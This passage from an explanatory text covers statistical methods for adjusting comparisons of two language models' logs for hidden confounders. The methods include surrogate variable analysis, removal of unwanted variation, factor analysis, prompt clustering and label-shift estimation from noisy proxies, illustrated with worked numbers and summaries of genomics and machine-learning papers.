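In a more realistic test, Leek and Storey looked for genes whose activity changes with age, using samples of two types of kidney tissue from 133 patients. They withheld the tissue label, and the top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with it. Without adjustment, 422 genes were significant. Adjusting for the true label raised this to 795, and adjusting for the surrogate raised it to 538 or 563 (the paper gives both figures). The surrogate clearly recovered the tissue type, but adjusting for it added only about a third as many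 genes as adjusting for the label.

Later versions of SVA replace the subset with weights. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2018), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, describe a procedure that repeats in rounds. Each round weights every measurement by the estimated probability that the hidden factor affects it and the comparison does not. For example, if the factor affects a measurement with probability 0.9 and, given that it does, the comparison also affects it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The procedure then multiplies each measurement by its weight and decomposes the weighted table to get a new estimate of the factor, which it uses to update the weights in the next round.

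In simulations by Parker and colleagues, the benefit of this correction fell away when the hidden factor and the outcome were correlated above 0.85, because SVA could no longer separate them. The correlation between which model answered and whether the prompt was hard is well below that limit, at about 0.41 if the two logs are the same size.

An evaluator should still be careful with SVA. In the simulations in Díaz (2017), *Causality and Surrogate Variable Analysis*, SVA made significance tests much closer to valid than rival methods did, but it did not significantly improve the effect estimates in the basic scenario. This matters more to someone comparing two models, who mostly wants to know the size of the gap, than to a biologist narrowing down a list of 20,000 genes.

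SVA also removes whatever shared variation it finds, whether or not it is a nuisance. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that it can remove biological differences that are important but unknown. A few places in the yeast genome influence the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes, and in Leek and Storey's test, SVA removed most of these links without using any genetic data. This helped Leek and Storey, who were looking for more local influences, and the number they detected rose from 1,604 to 1,894. But it would have ruined a study of the far-reaching ones. Deciding which component is the nuisance therefore requires information from outside the decomposition.

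### Removal of unwanted variation

Researchers use SVA to look for measurements that respond to the hidden factor but not to the comparison. Sometimes they already know which measurements these are, and can use them as negative controls. In *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012) proposed using negative controls to separate the unwanted variation from the biology. The resulting family of methods is called *removal of unwanted variation*, or RUV.

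The original version, RUV-2, first estimates the hidden factor by decomposing the control measurements alone, then regresses all the other measurements on X and the estimated factor. The comparison cannot affect the controls, so the estimated factor cannot contain the effect of interest.

A later version, RUV-4, makes use of the fact that the other measurements carry information about the factor too:

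1. Regress every measurement on X. Estimate the loadings from the residuals of all the measurements, controls included.
2. Take the raw differences between the groups on the controls, and use the loadings to work out how much the factor differs between the groups.
3. For every other measurement, subtract its loading times that difference.

All of this depends on an equation that follows from the model:

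raw difference = true effect + loading × difference in the factor

For a control the true effect is zero, which leaves the difference in the factor as the only unknown.

Suppose the company with the two logs wants to know whether model B writes longer answers than model A to prompts of the same difficulty. It has three negative controls, and it expresses each measurement in units of that measurement's own noise. The first step of RUV-4 has given it the loadings:

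| Measurement | Loading | Raw difference (B − A) | Due to the factor | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: number of conditions in the prompt | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Control: length of model C's answer | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Control: length of the prompt | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Target: length of the logged answer | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

All three controls give 0.3 (0.30/1, 0.60/2 and 0.15/0.5), so the factor is 0.3 higher in log B. That alone should make B's answers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 longer, but they are only 0.10 longer, so on equally difficult prompts B's answers are 0.35 *shorter* than A's.

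With real data the controls won't agree exactly, and RUV-4 fits the difference by least squares:

difference in the factor = sum of (loading × raw difference) / sum of (loading²)

In the example this is 1.575 / 5.25 = 0.3. Controls with larger loadings get more weight, so a bad control with a large loading distorts the estimate more. If the raw difference for model C's answers were 0.90 for some unrelated reason, such as a change to C between the two runs, the estimate would rise to 0.41 and the adjusted difference would become −0.52. The company could at least notice that something was wrong, because the other two controls would still give 0.3, but it couldn't make this comparison with only one control.

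The same equation recovers the true gap in grades between the two logs. Model C scores 50 points lower on hard prompts than on easy ones, and 20 points lower on log B's prompts than on log A's, so the share of hard prompts must be 0.4 higher in log B. A scores 50 points lower on hard prompts and B scores 47 lower, an average of 48.5. The factor therefore contributes −48.5 × 0.4 = −19.4 points to the raw gap of −15.2, which leaves B ahead by 4.2 points. The equation cannot show that B's lead is larger on hard prompts, because it allows only one loading for both A and B.

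Good controls are probably easier to find in AI evaluation than in genetics. Gerard and Stephens list two kinds that geneticists use: "spike-in" controls, which are molecules added to each sample in the laboratory, and "housekeeping" genes, which cells need for basic functions. Using housekeeping genes as controls requires a biological assumption that could be wrong, while using features of an opening prompt does not. The harder requirement in AI evaluation is that the controls respond to the right factor. For example, if the two logs differ in how ambiguous their prompts are, and ambiguity doesn't affect prompt length, then prompt length is useless as a control.

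Some users of RUV accept imperfect controls. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts a set of genes as controls if using them helps to remove unwanted variation, as judged by several metrics. This seems reasonable when the metrics are independent of the result, for the same reason that an evaluator should choose a list of proxies in advance.

RUV also cannot help if the factor and the comparison coincide completely, as *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* points out. If all of log A's prompts were easy and all of log B's were hard, difficulty would not vary within either log, so RUV could not estimate its loadings from the residuals.

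Wang and colleagues prove that when the factors are strong and there are many controls, the estimates are as precise, in large samples, as if the researcher had observed the factors directly. With around 30 controls, the uncertainty in the estimated factors is still large enough that the standard errors should include it.

### If nobody can name a control

We have to assume something about the effects. With *p* measurements and *r* hidden factors, we have only *p* raw differences from which to estimate *p* true effects and *r* differences in the factors. In the example, the company could fit the four raw differences perfectly by concluding that the prompts are the same in both logs and that the model's effects are 0.30, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10. The only reason to reject this conclusion is that model B cannot have changed the length of a prompt somebody else wrote, a fact that is not in the table.

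The effects are not *identifiable*, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not determine them uniquely. Bing, Ning and Xu (2020), in *Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables*, prove this for a general version of the model and show that the part of the effects orthogonal to the loadings can still be identified. To find that part, the company would fit a single multiple of the loadings to all four raw differences, which gives a multiple of 0.23, and subtract it, which leaves 0.07, 0.14, 0.035 and −0.245. The last number has the right sign but understates the true effect of −0.35, and the first three should be zero. These figures would equal the true effects only if the true effects were orthogonal to the loadings.

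The main alternative to negative controls is to assume that most of the true effects are zero, without specifying which. Dividing each raw difference in the table by its loading gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.067. If at most one of the four measurements has a real effect, the difference in the factor must be 0.3, because any other value would imply at least three real effects. The estimated effect for the logged answers is again −0.35.

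Wang and colleagues give the exact condition. If the loadings are sufficiently varied, at most (*p* − *r*)/2 of the effects, rounded down, may differ from zero. With four measurements (*p*) and one factor (*r*), only one effect may differ from zero. In practice, they fit the raw differences to the loadings with a *robust regression*, which limits the influence of outliers, in this case the measurements with real effects.

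A similar result holds for the reverse problem, with many treatments and a single outcome. *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2021) credits it to Miao and colleagues, and notes that the data can sometimes contradict the assumption. Here, the data would have contradicted it if the four ratios had been 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because no value of the factor could then have made three of the effects zero.

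The assumption is plausible for genes, since a disease may well leave most of them unaffected, but much less plausible for two language models. Model B's answers may differ from A's in length, layout, tone and accuracy, so the value that most of these measurements support could easily be wrong. The assumption is safer if most of the columns describe the prompt, but then the evaluator might as well designate those columns as negative controls.

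### Many sets of factors fit equally well

With two or more hidden factors, different sets of factors can also fit the data equally well. Suppose difficulty moves only the first of two measurements and ambiguity moves only the second, each with a loading of 1. We could replace these factors with "difficulty plus ambiguity" and "difficulty minus ambiguity", each divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1. The loadings would become 0.71 and 0.71 for the first measurement, and 0.71 and −0.71 for the second, but the variances and correlations would be exactly the same. Rotating the axes by any other angle would work too, so statisticians call this *rotation ambiguity*. A factor's scale is also arbitrary, because doubling the factor and halving its loadings leaves its contribution to each measurement unchanged.

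Rotating the factors does not affect the adjusted differences if the evaluator adjusts for all of the factors together, because, as Wang and colleagues show, the resulting changes in the loadings and in the factor differences cancel out. The choice of rotation does matter to anyone who wants to name a factor, or to remove one and keep another. Software for ordinary principal components always returns the same ones, but only because it requires each component to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, and there is no reason why difficulty should follow that rule.

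Varimax, a common method for choosing a rotation, tries to make most loadings either large or close to zero. It favours simple descriptions, which make the factors easier to interpret but do not prove that they are real.

### Shared variance and total variance

Principal components also fail to distinguish variance that measurements share from variance that belongs to only one of them. Suppose ten measurements each have a loading of 0.5 on a hidden factor and noise with variance 1. The component that represents the factor then has a variance of 10 × 0.5² + 1 = 3.5. If an eleventh measurement is unrelated to the factor but has noise with variance 6, that measurement by itself becomes the first principal component.

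*Factor analysis* avoids this by giving each measurement its own noise variance. It looks for loadings that explain how the measurements vary *together*:

covariance of the measurements = GᵀG + a diagonal matrix of noise variances

The noisy eleventh measurement has no covariance with the others, so all of its variance goes into the diagonal matrix. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would also have worked here, but it doesn't make the noise equal, since a measurement with a large loading then has a smaller share of noise than one with a small loading. Bing and colleagues warn that unequal noise can bias principal components, especially when there are few measurements.

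Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose factor analysis for this reason when they studied the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks. Each row of their table is a model, not a prompt. The eight factors they found didn't always match the tasks' apparent subjects. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA loaded mainly on a factor for graduate-level reasoning, and TriviaQA on one for understanding long documents.

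The strongest factor in data of this kind may be a variable that was already recorded. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that a standard factor analysis of benchmark scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that explicitly included size fit better. It makes sense to do the same with a log, and put anything known about the prompts or the models into X before searching for hidden factors.

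Grades that are simply right or wrong don't fit a linear model with constant noise, so the usual solution is a logistic factor model, which puts the factors and loadings through the same σ function that Arena uses for votes. The choice of model can matter a lot. *Simultaneous inference for generalized linear models with unmeasured confounders* (2023) tested a linear method of confounder adjustment on gene counts, many of which were zero. Its test statistics were even more poorly calibrated than those of a generalised linear model without the adjustment.

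### How many components to keep

Every table has as many components as columns (if there are enough rows), and most of them are noise. Kaiser's rule, a popular way to choose which to keep, can retain noise because it keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single standardised measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on finding structure in AI benchmarks, explains that even pure noise gives a first eigenvalue above 1. The first component is the direction with the most variance, and in a finite sample some direction always has a variance above 1 by chance.

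*Parallel analysis*, which Horn proposed in 1965, measures this effect directly:

1. Generate a table of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one. (Another option is to shuffle each column of the real table separately, which destroys any relationship between columns.)
2. Compute its eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this many times, and note a high percentile, such as the 95th, for the first eigenvalue, the second, and so on.
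4. Keep the leading components of the real table for as long as their eigenvalues exceed these thresholds.

The correction can be large. In a table of pure noise the size of the one Maimon and colleagues analysed, with 60 rows and 44 columns, the first eigenvalue would be about 3.2. They used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule alone would not have stopped them from keeping factors that were only noise. Their eight factors may still be real, because when a few strong factors explain most of the variance, less noise is left over and its eigenvalues are smaller. For the same reason, parallel analysis can be too strict about the weaker factors in a table with one very strong factor. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the uniquely correct number.

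When the number of factors is uncertain, keeping one too many is usually better than keeping one too few, because a missing factor leaves its confounding in place. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* reports that the version of RUV it uses is generally, but not always, robust to overestimating the number of factors.

### How small a subgroup can be and still show up

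Some hidden factors are too weak for principal components to detect at all, and it is possible to calculate where the limit lies. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share *s* of the prompts, and belonging to it shifts the *p* measurements by a vector *d*. All measurements have independent noise with variance 1. Membership of the subgroup is either 0 or 1, so its variance is *s*(1 − *s*), and the covariance matrix of the measurements is:

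I + s(1 − s) d dᵀ

This is a *spiked covariance model*. The variance is 1 in every direction except along *d*, where it is 1 + *ℓ*, with *ℓ* = *s*(1 − *s*)|*d*|². An infinite sample would reveal any spike, however small. With *n* rows, random matrix theory gives two results for large tables:

- Noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to (1 + √(p/n))².
- A sufficiently large spike produces an eigenvalue of (1 + ℓ)(1 + p/(nℓ)).

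The second expression has its minimum at *ℓ* = √(*p*/*n*), where it equals (1 + √(*p*/*n*))², the upper edge of the noise. A spike above this value produces an eigenvalue that stands clear of the noise. For a smaller spike the second formula no longer holds: the eigenvalue disappears into the noise, and the first component has essentially no relation to *d*. The subgroup is therefore visible only if:

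s(1 − s)|d|² > √(p/n)

With 200 measurements of each of 1,000 prompts and |*d*| = 2, the right-hand side is √0.2, or 0.447, so *s*(1 − *s*) must exceed 0.112, and the share must exceed about 13%. The share must also be below about 87%, because a subgroup that contains nearly all the prompts is as hard to detect as one that contains very few. With the 10,000 prompts in each of the company's logs, a share of 3.7% would be enough.

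A subgroup just above the limit is detectable but poorly estimated. If 20% of the 1,000 prompts are hard, as in log A, the first eigenvalue should be about 2.15, while noise alone can produce eigenvalues up to 2.09. The correlation between the component's weights and the true direction is only about 0.62. Even with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the correlation is 0.82. Adjusting for this component would remove only part of the confounding, as adjusting for a noisy label does.

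More measurements help only if the subgroup affects them. Adding 600 columns of pure noise to the 200 would raise the minimum share from 13% to 34%. But if the subgroup shifted the new columns as much as the original 200, |*d*|² would be four times as large, and the minimum share would fall to about 6%.

The limit applies to principal components, not to every method. A shift of length 2 might consist of 0.14 in each of 200 measurements, which is too small to notice in any single column. It might instead be entirely in one column. A subgroup with a share of 10% would then raise that column's variance from 1 to 1.36, about eight standard errors with 1,000 prompts. An analyst who knew the noise level and checked the columns one at a time would find it easily, although the first principal component would miss it.

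## Hidden subgroups: clustering prompts and estimating their shares

Principal components give every prompt a score on a continuous scale. That suits a hidden factor such as the number of reasoning steps a question needs, but some hidden factors are discrete, such as whether a prompt asks for a translation. In the two logs, difficulty has only two values, so the share of easy prompts in each log fully describes its prompt mix.

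When a discrete factor splits prompts into unknown subgroups, the evaluator has to find them, usually by clustering. If the evaluator already knows each subgroup's *profile*, for example that 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard prompts are short, they only have to estimate the subgroups' shares. This is much easier because it does not require sorting any single prompt correctly.

### How to cluster prompts

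The usual procedure starts from embeddings:

1. **Embed.** Pool the prompts from both logs and turn each one into a vector. Pooling ensures that "cluster 3" means the same thing in both logs.
2. **Normalise.** Scale every vector to length 1, so that the distance between two prompts depends only on the angle between their vectors (their *cosine similarity*). Many analysts also reduce the number of dimensions at this point.
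3. **Cluster.** The *k-means* algorithm picks *k* starting centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *Agglomerative* clustering instead starts with every prompt in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two most similar clusters.
4. **Choose the number of clusters.** For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The prompt's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and a common choice is the *k* with the highest average score.
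5. **Compare.** Count each cluster's share of each log, and compare the models within clusters.

None of these steps tests whether subgroups exist. If prompts vary along a single bell curve, k-means with *k* = 2 still splits them at the mean and puts the centres 0.8 standard deviations either side of it. The two clusters then account for 64% of the variance, which looks like evidence of real subgroups.

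*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) tests for clusters with the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances between neighbouring prompts with the distances from random points to the nearest prompt. Values near 0.5 indicate evenly scattered data and values near 1 indicate strong clustering. All 15 benchmarks or benchmark subsets scored above 0.6, from 0.609 for copyright requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.896 for world history questions in MMLU. These scores are weaker evidence of separate clusters than they seem, because the random points are spread uniformly, and a single round cloud with a dense middle would also score above 0.5. The copyright requests have the lowest score, yet the paper describes their plotted embeddings as well-separated groups.

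### What clusters have found in image classifiers

Much of the evidence on finding hidden subgroups comes from image classification, where researchers can hide labels they already have and check whether clustering recovers them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes GEORGE, a method from 2020. GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier, then clusters the images of each class separately, using the activations from the layer before the output. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE deliberately splits the data into too many clusters and then filters out the spurious ones.

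The researchers wanted to know how badly the classifier did on its worst subgroup. They used the accuracy on the worst cluster as an estimate:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | True worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

In the first task, the classifier did poorly on birds photographed against the wrong background, and in the second, on blond men, who made up only 6% of the blond faces. On average over the data sets, the worst cluster's score was less than half as far from the true score on the worst subgroup as the overall score was. Clustering is therefore useful for detecting weak subgroups, even though it understated how poorly the classifier did on them in the first two tasks.

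GEORGE also found a subgroup the researchers had not been looking for. In a set of skin images, most runs produced a cluster of harmless lesions of which at least 77% had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in the other clusters. The classifier scored lower on these lesions than it did overall.

The clusters were much less reliable for counting. The best cluster for blond men contained about 88% of them, but only about 14% of its images were blond men. At those rates, the cluster holds nearly 38% of all blond faces, about six times the true share of blond men. Clustering embeddings from a different, pretrained network raised the 14% to 93%, but the original activations worked better on the other data sets.

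Sohoni and colleagues give a good reason to use the classifier's own activations. If two subgroups have the same activations in the final layer, the classifier must treat them the same, so any subgroup on which it does worse must be at least partly separable in that layer. An embedding from a separate model may not separate that subgroup at all.

More recently, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used clustering to monitor medical classifiers without correct labels for the clustered images. They combined embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with the classifier's own predictions, and fitted a mixture of 15 subgroups. To test the method, they added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright lines, and made both correlate with the disease. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed most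 of the resulting differences in accuracy. The clusters revealed these differences without information about either artefact.

On unaltered X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. Splitting the same images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, produced no group with accuracy that low. The clusters also did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. In a second data set, of skin lesions, they corresponded to visible features such as the lesion's size and colour. Recorded attributes are therefore a poor guide to where a model fails, but clusters reflect whatever varies most in the chosen features, which may not be what the evaluator cares about.

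### Clusters that follow the wrong thing

With prompts, the strongest pattern in the embeddings is usually topic. Suppose the company clusters its two logs and gets a clean split into cooking and programming. Cooking makes up 70% of log A and 30% of log B, so the company has found a large and real shift in the prompt mix. But within each log, suppose cooking and programming prompts are equally likely to be hard. Then the comparison looks like this:

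| Cluster | Share of log A | A correct | Share of log B | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 70% | 80% | 30% | 64.8% |
| Programming | 30% | 80% | 70% | 64.8% |

Adjusting for topic leaves the gap at −15.2 points. This adjustment does not account for difficulty at all, but the company might reasonably conclude that it has accounted for the prompt mix and that model B is worse. The company could not detect the problem from the silhouette score, which would be high because the topics are well separated.

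Clustering on whether the model got the answer right would not fix this, even though correctness is closer to difficulty, because the method is circular. If the company calls every prompt with a correct answer "easy" and every other prompt "hard", both models score 100% on easy prompts and 0% on hard ones, and the whole 15.2-point gap becomes a composition effect. The same would happen to any two models, however different they were.

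A milder version of this problem affects the clusters in Bissoto and colleagues. Their method has a setting for how much weight to give the classifier's predictions. As they increased it, the differences in accuracy between clusters grew, but eventually the clusters became less coherent, so they chose a setting just before coherence dropped sharply. In the skin data, this produced a cluster with 721 harmless lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%, so the classifier must have labelled well over 90% of the harmless lesions malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in this data set, so any cluster built largely from "malignant" predictions will have a low accuracy. The cluster is still worth a doctor's attention, but its low accuracy is not good evidence of a distinct kind of lesion that the classifier tends to get wrong.

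Circularity is less of a danger when the outcomes come from other models. Ailem and colleagues grouped benchmark prompts by which of many models answered them correctly, so no single model determined its own subgroups. The company could similarly send both sets of prompts to several outside models and cluster the prompts by the grades those models receive.

### Clusters in language model evaluation

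Llewellyn and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, use clusters to correct benchmark scores. Their concern is that many test prompts are near-copies of one another, so a benchmark of 60 prompts may contain far fewer than 60 independent tests. Their model works as follows:

1. Treat the number of clusters, *S*, as unknown, with a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
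2. For each possible *S*, form the clusters by agglomerative clustering of the embeddings.
3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same probability of success. Before seeing any results, treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
4. Give more weight to the values of *S* that explain the observed successes and failures better.
5. Report the average of the cluster probabilities, counting every cluster equally.

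The researchers tried this on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that tests language models for security weaknesses. They sent each prompt 25 times to two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Their error in predicting results on held-out prompts was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignore clusters. The number of independent tests was 1.3 to 5.6 times smaller than the number of prompts. The researchers made sure that every group of near-copies appeared in both the held-out prompts and the rest, so these error reductions apply to new prompts similar to those already seen.

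The correction also affected which model looked safer. On one set, attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. Correcting with clusters from sentence embeddings changed these rates to 26% and 24%. Correcting with hand-labelled clusters changed them to 20% and 23%, so Mamba looked safer. Most of the original difference evidently came from how many variants of each attack the benchmark included.

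Counting clusters equally makes sense for a benchmark whose authors wrote many variants of the same attack, but less so for a usage log, where the number of similar prompts reflects what customers want. If the company's clusters matched difficulty exactly, equal weights would give A 65% and B 69.5%. That puts the right model ahead, but it assumes an even mix of easy and hard prompts, which neither set of customers has. If the algorithm split the easy prompts into three clusters and left the hard ones in one, the assumed mix would be 75% easy. The method is also somewhat circular, because the number of clusters depends partly on each model's own results, so two models can get different weights on the same benchmark.

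*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters for another purpose, to find where a model differs from a modified version of itself. The method groups prompts into contexts, using k-means on embeddings or a data set's existing categories, and both models answer every prompt. For each context, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then uses this description to try to tell which model wrote new answers from the same context. The method keeps a description only if the second model does better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

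The method passed a basic test. When the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden persona, at least one description identified it in every run, even though they left out the context that matched the persona. They then tried it on real modifications, with 135 contexts based on personality and values and 50 based on short biographical and similar completions:

| Modification | Personality contexts with a confirmed difference | Completion contexts with a confirmed difference |
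|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

The counts are averages over three runs. According to one description, the fact-edited model often turned entertainers into political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. One of the edits was about the capital of Albania.

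This design is much safer than clustering two separate logs because both models answer the same prompts, so a bad cluster can hide a difference between them but cannot create one. Testing each description on prompts that weren't used to produce it also guards against circularity. However, the result for unlearning depends heavily on the prompts. An evaluator who used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects.

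### Estimating shares from a noisy label

Suppose the company gives up on finding new subgroups and returns to its 80%-accurate length label. This time it knows the 80% figure, perhaps from an audit of a few hundred prompts. The label calls 44% of log B easy. If *s* is the true share of easy prompts, these must consist of 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones:

0.44 = 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.6*s*

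Therefore *s* = (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 40%, which is correct. For log A, where 68% of the prompts are labelled easy, the same formula gives 80%. The label is wrong for one prompt in five, but the formula gives the exact shares because it corrects for the known effect of these errors on the total.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, develop this method for any number of classes. Their example is a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In August it flags 0.1% of patients, roughly the true rate at the time, but in January it flags 5%. To find the new rate of pneumonia, they assume *label shift*, meaning that the share of each class has changed but cases within a class look the same as before. The classifier's error rates within each class then also stay the same, so for every label *i*:

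share given label *i* = sum over classes *j* of (probability that class *j* gets label *i* × true share of class *j*)

The probabilities form a *confusion matrix*, **C**, which the evaluator estimates from cases with known classes. If **m** is the list of observed label shares and **s** the list of true shares, the equations become **m** = **Cs**, and the solution is **s** = **C**⁻¹**m**. For the length label:

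- **C** has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).
- **C**⁻¹ has rows (1.333, −0.333) and (−0.333, 1.333).
- The share of easy prompts in log B is 1.333 × 0.44 − 0.333 × 0.56 = 0.40.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as **C** has an inverse. **C** has no inverse if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, and if it can barely tell them apart, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimated shares. With 10,000 prompts and labels that are right 80% of the time, the estimated share has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the labels are right only 55% of the time, we divide by 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the margin grows to about 10 points. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses, which means we can't estimate their separate shares but keeps the other estimates accurate.

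*Label shift* is a strong assumption. The researchers changed the class shares themselves in their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, so the assumption was true by construction. In the two logs, it fails if only A's customers type on phones and so write shorter prompts. The paper describes a partial check, which reweights the cases with known classes to match the estimated shares and tests whether their other features then resemble those of the new data. If they don't, something other than the shares has changed.

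An older alternative uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that this method estimates the shares by maximum likelihood, treating the classifier's outputs as if they were the true probabilities. It starts with a guess at the shares, adjusts each prompt's probabilities to fit that guess, averages them to get new shares, and repeats. This uses more of the information in each prompt, but the estimates can be wrong if the classifier is overconfident.

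### Recovering the subgroup scores

The company mostly wants to know how each model did on easy and hard prompts, and the same inversion can tell it. In log B, 64.8% of the prompts got a correct answer, and 35.28% both got a correct answer and carry the label "easy". If the label makes its usual errors among the correctly answered prompts, then:

share that is easy and answered correctly = (0.3528 − 0.2 × 0.648) / 0.6 = 0.372

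Easy prompts make up 40% of the log, so B's score on them is 0.372 / 0.40 = 93%. The remaining correct answers, 27.6% of the log, come from the 60% of prompts that are hard, so B's score on those is 0.276 / 0.60 = 46%. For log A, the same calculation gives 90% on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. The company now has the averages it would have computed from the missing column, and can use them to recover B's true lead of 4.2 points, without knowing the difficulty of any individual prompt.

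Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, use this kind of inversion to measure whether a classifier treats demographic groups differently when nobody has recorded the groups. Companies often guess a person's group from a name or postcode and compare the guessed groups directly. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, guessing race from surnames made a disparity of more than 0.10 look like 0.02. The same shrinkage occurs in the two logs, where B's true scores on easy and hard prompts are 47 points apart, but its scores on prompts *labelled* easy and hard differ by only 27.5.

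The recovered scores are only as good as three conditions:

- **The company knows the error rate.** If it assumes 80% but the label is really right 75% of the time, the calculation puts B 2.8 points *behind* A.
- **The error rate is the same in both logs.** Otherwise, the company needs a separate rate for each log.
- **Within a subgroup, errors are unrelated to correctness.** Suppose the label mistakes 25% of the hard prompts that B answers correctly for easy ones, but only 16% of those it gets wrong. The overall error rate on hard prompts is still 20%, but the calculation now gives B 99% on easy prompts and 42% on hard ones.

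The last condition is the hardest to check because the wrong results look plausible. A larger violation would be easier to notice because it would produce an impossible score, such as 105%.

### Error rates from three proxies

If the company has no audit to measure the error rates, it can still work them out from how often three labels agree, provided the labels' errors are independent within each subgroup.

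Suppose it has the length label, the word label from before, and a third label based on the type of customer account. They are right 80%, 80% and 70% of the time, on easy and hard prompts alike, but the company doesn't know this. Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, a little algebra gives:

rate of agreement − rate of disagreement = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

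The company can observe the left-hand side for each pair:

| Pair of labels | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and words | 68% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Length and account | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |
| Words and account | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two differences that involve length and dividing by the third gives the square of the length label's term. This is 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36, so 2*p* − 1 = 0.6 and *p* = 80%. The other two accuracies follow by division. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same three equations to combine cheap, unreliable labels into training data. When there are more than three labels, it takes the mean or median of the estimates from all triplets.

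A label may also be better at spotting easy prompts than hard ones, in which case it has two error rates. Three labels then have six error rates, and the share of easy prompts is a seventh unknown. Three two-valued labels can occur in eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they provide exactly seven independent numbers. Two labels would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

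Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve this general case directly. They code the labels as +1 and −1, and write *b* for the share of one class minus the share of the other, and *π* for a label's average accuracy over the two classes. Then:

- covariance of two labels = (1 − *b*²)(2*π*₁ − 1)(2*π*₂ − 1)
- three-way covariance = −2*b*(1 − *b*²)(2*π*₁ − 1)(2*π*₂ − 1)(2*π*₃ − 1)

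The pairwise covariances give each label's accuracy up to a factor that depends on *b*, and the three-way covariance then determines *b*. In log B, with easy prompts coded as +1, the three-way covariance is about 0.055, which gives *b* = −0.2 and a 40% share of easy prompts. The labels' averages then give the separate error rates for easy and hard prompts. Similar algebra can estimate the reliability of several AI judges that grade the same answers.

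Zhu, Yao and colleagues apply the three-label idea separately to each outcome. In the two logs, this would mean estimating one set of label error rates for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, so that the rates could depend on correctness. They report that this measured disparity much more accurately than using the proxies directly, even when the proxies were right only about 69% of the time.

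As with two proxies, this works only if the labels' errors are independent of each other. Suppose the length and word labels tend to fail on the same prompts, so that they agree 80% of the time instead of 68%. The extra agreement would then be counted as accuracy, raising the length label's estimated accuracy to 89%. Using that estimate, the company would find B 4.8 points behind A.

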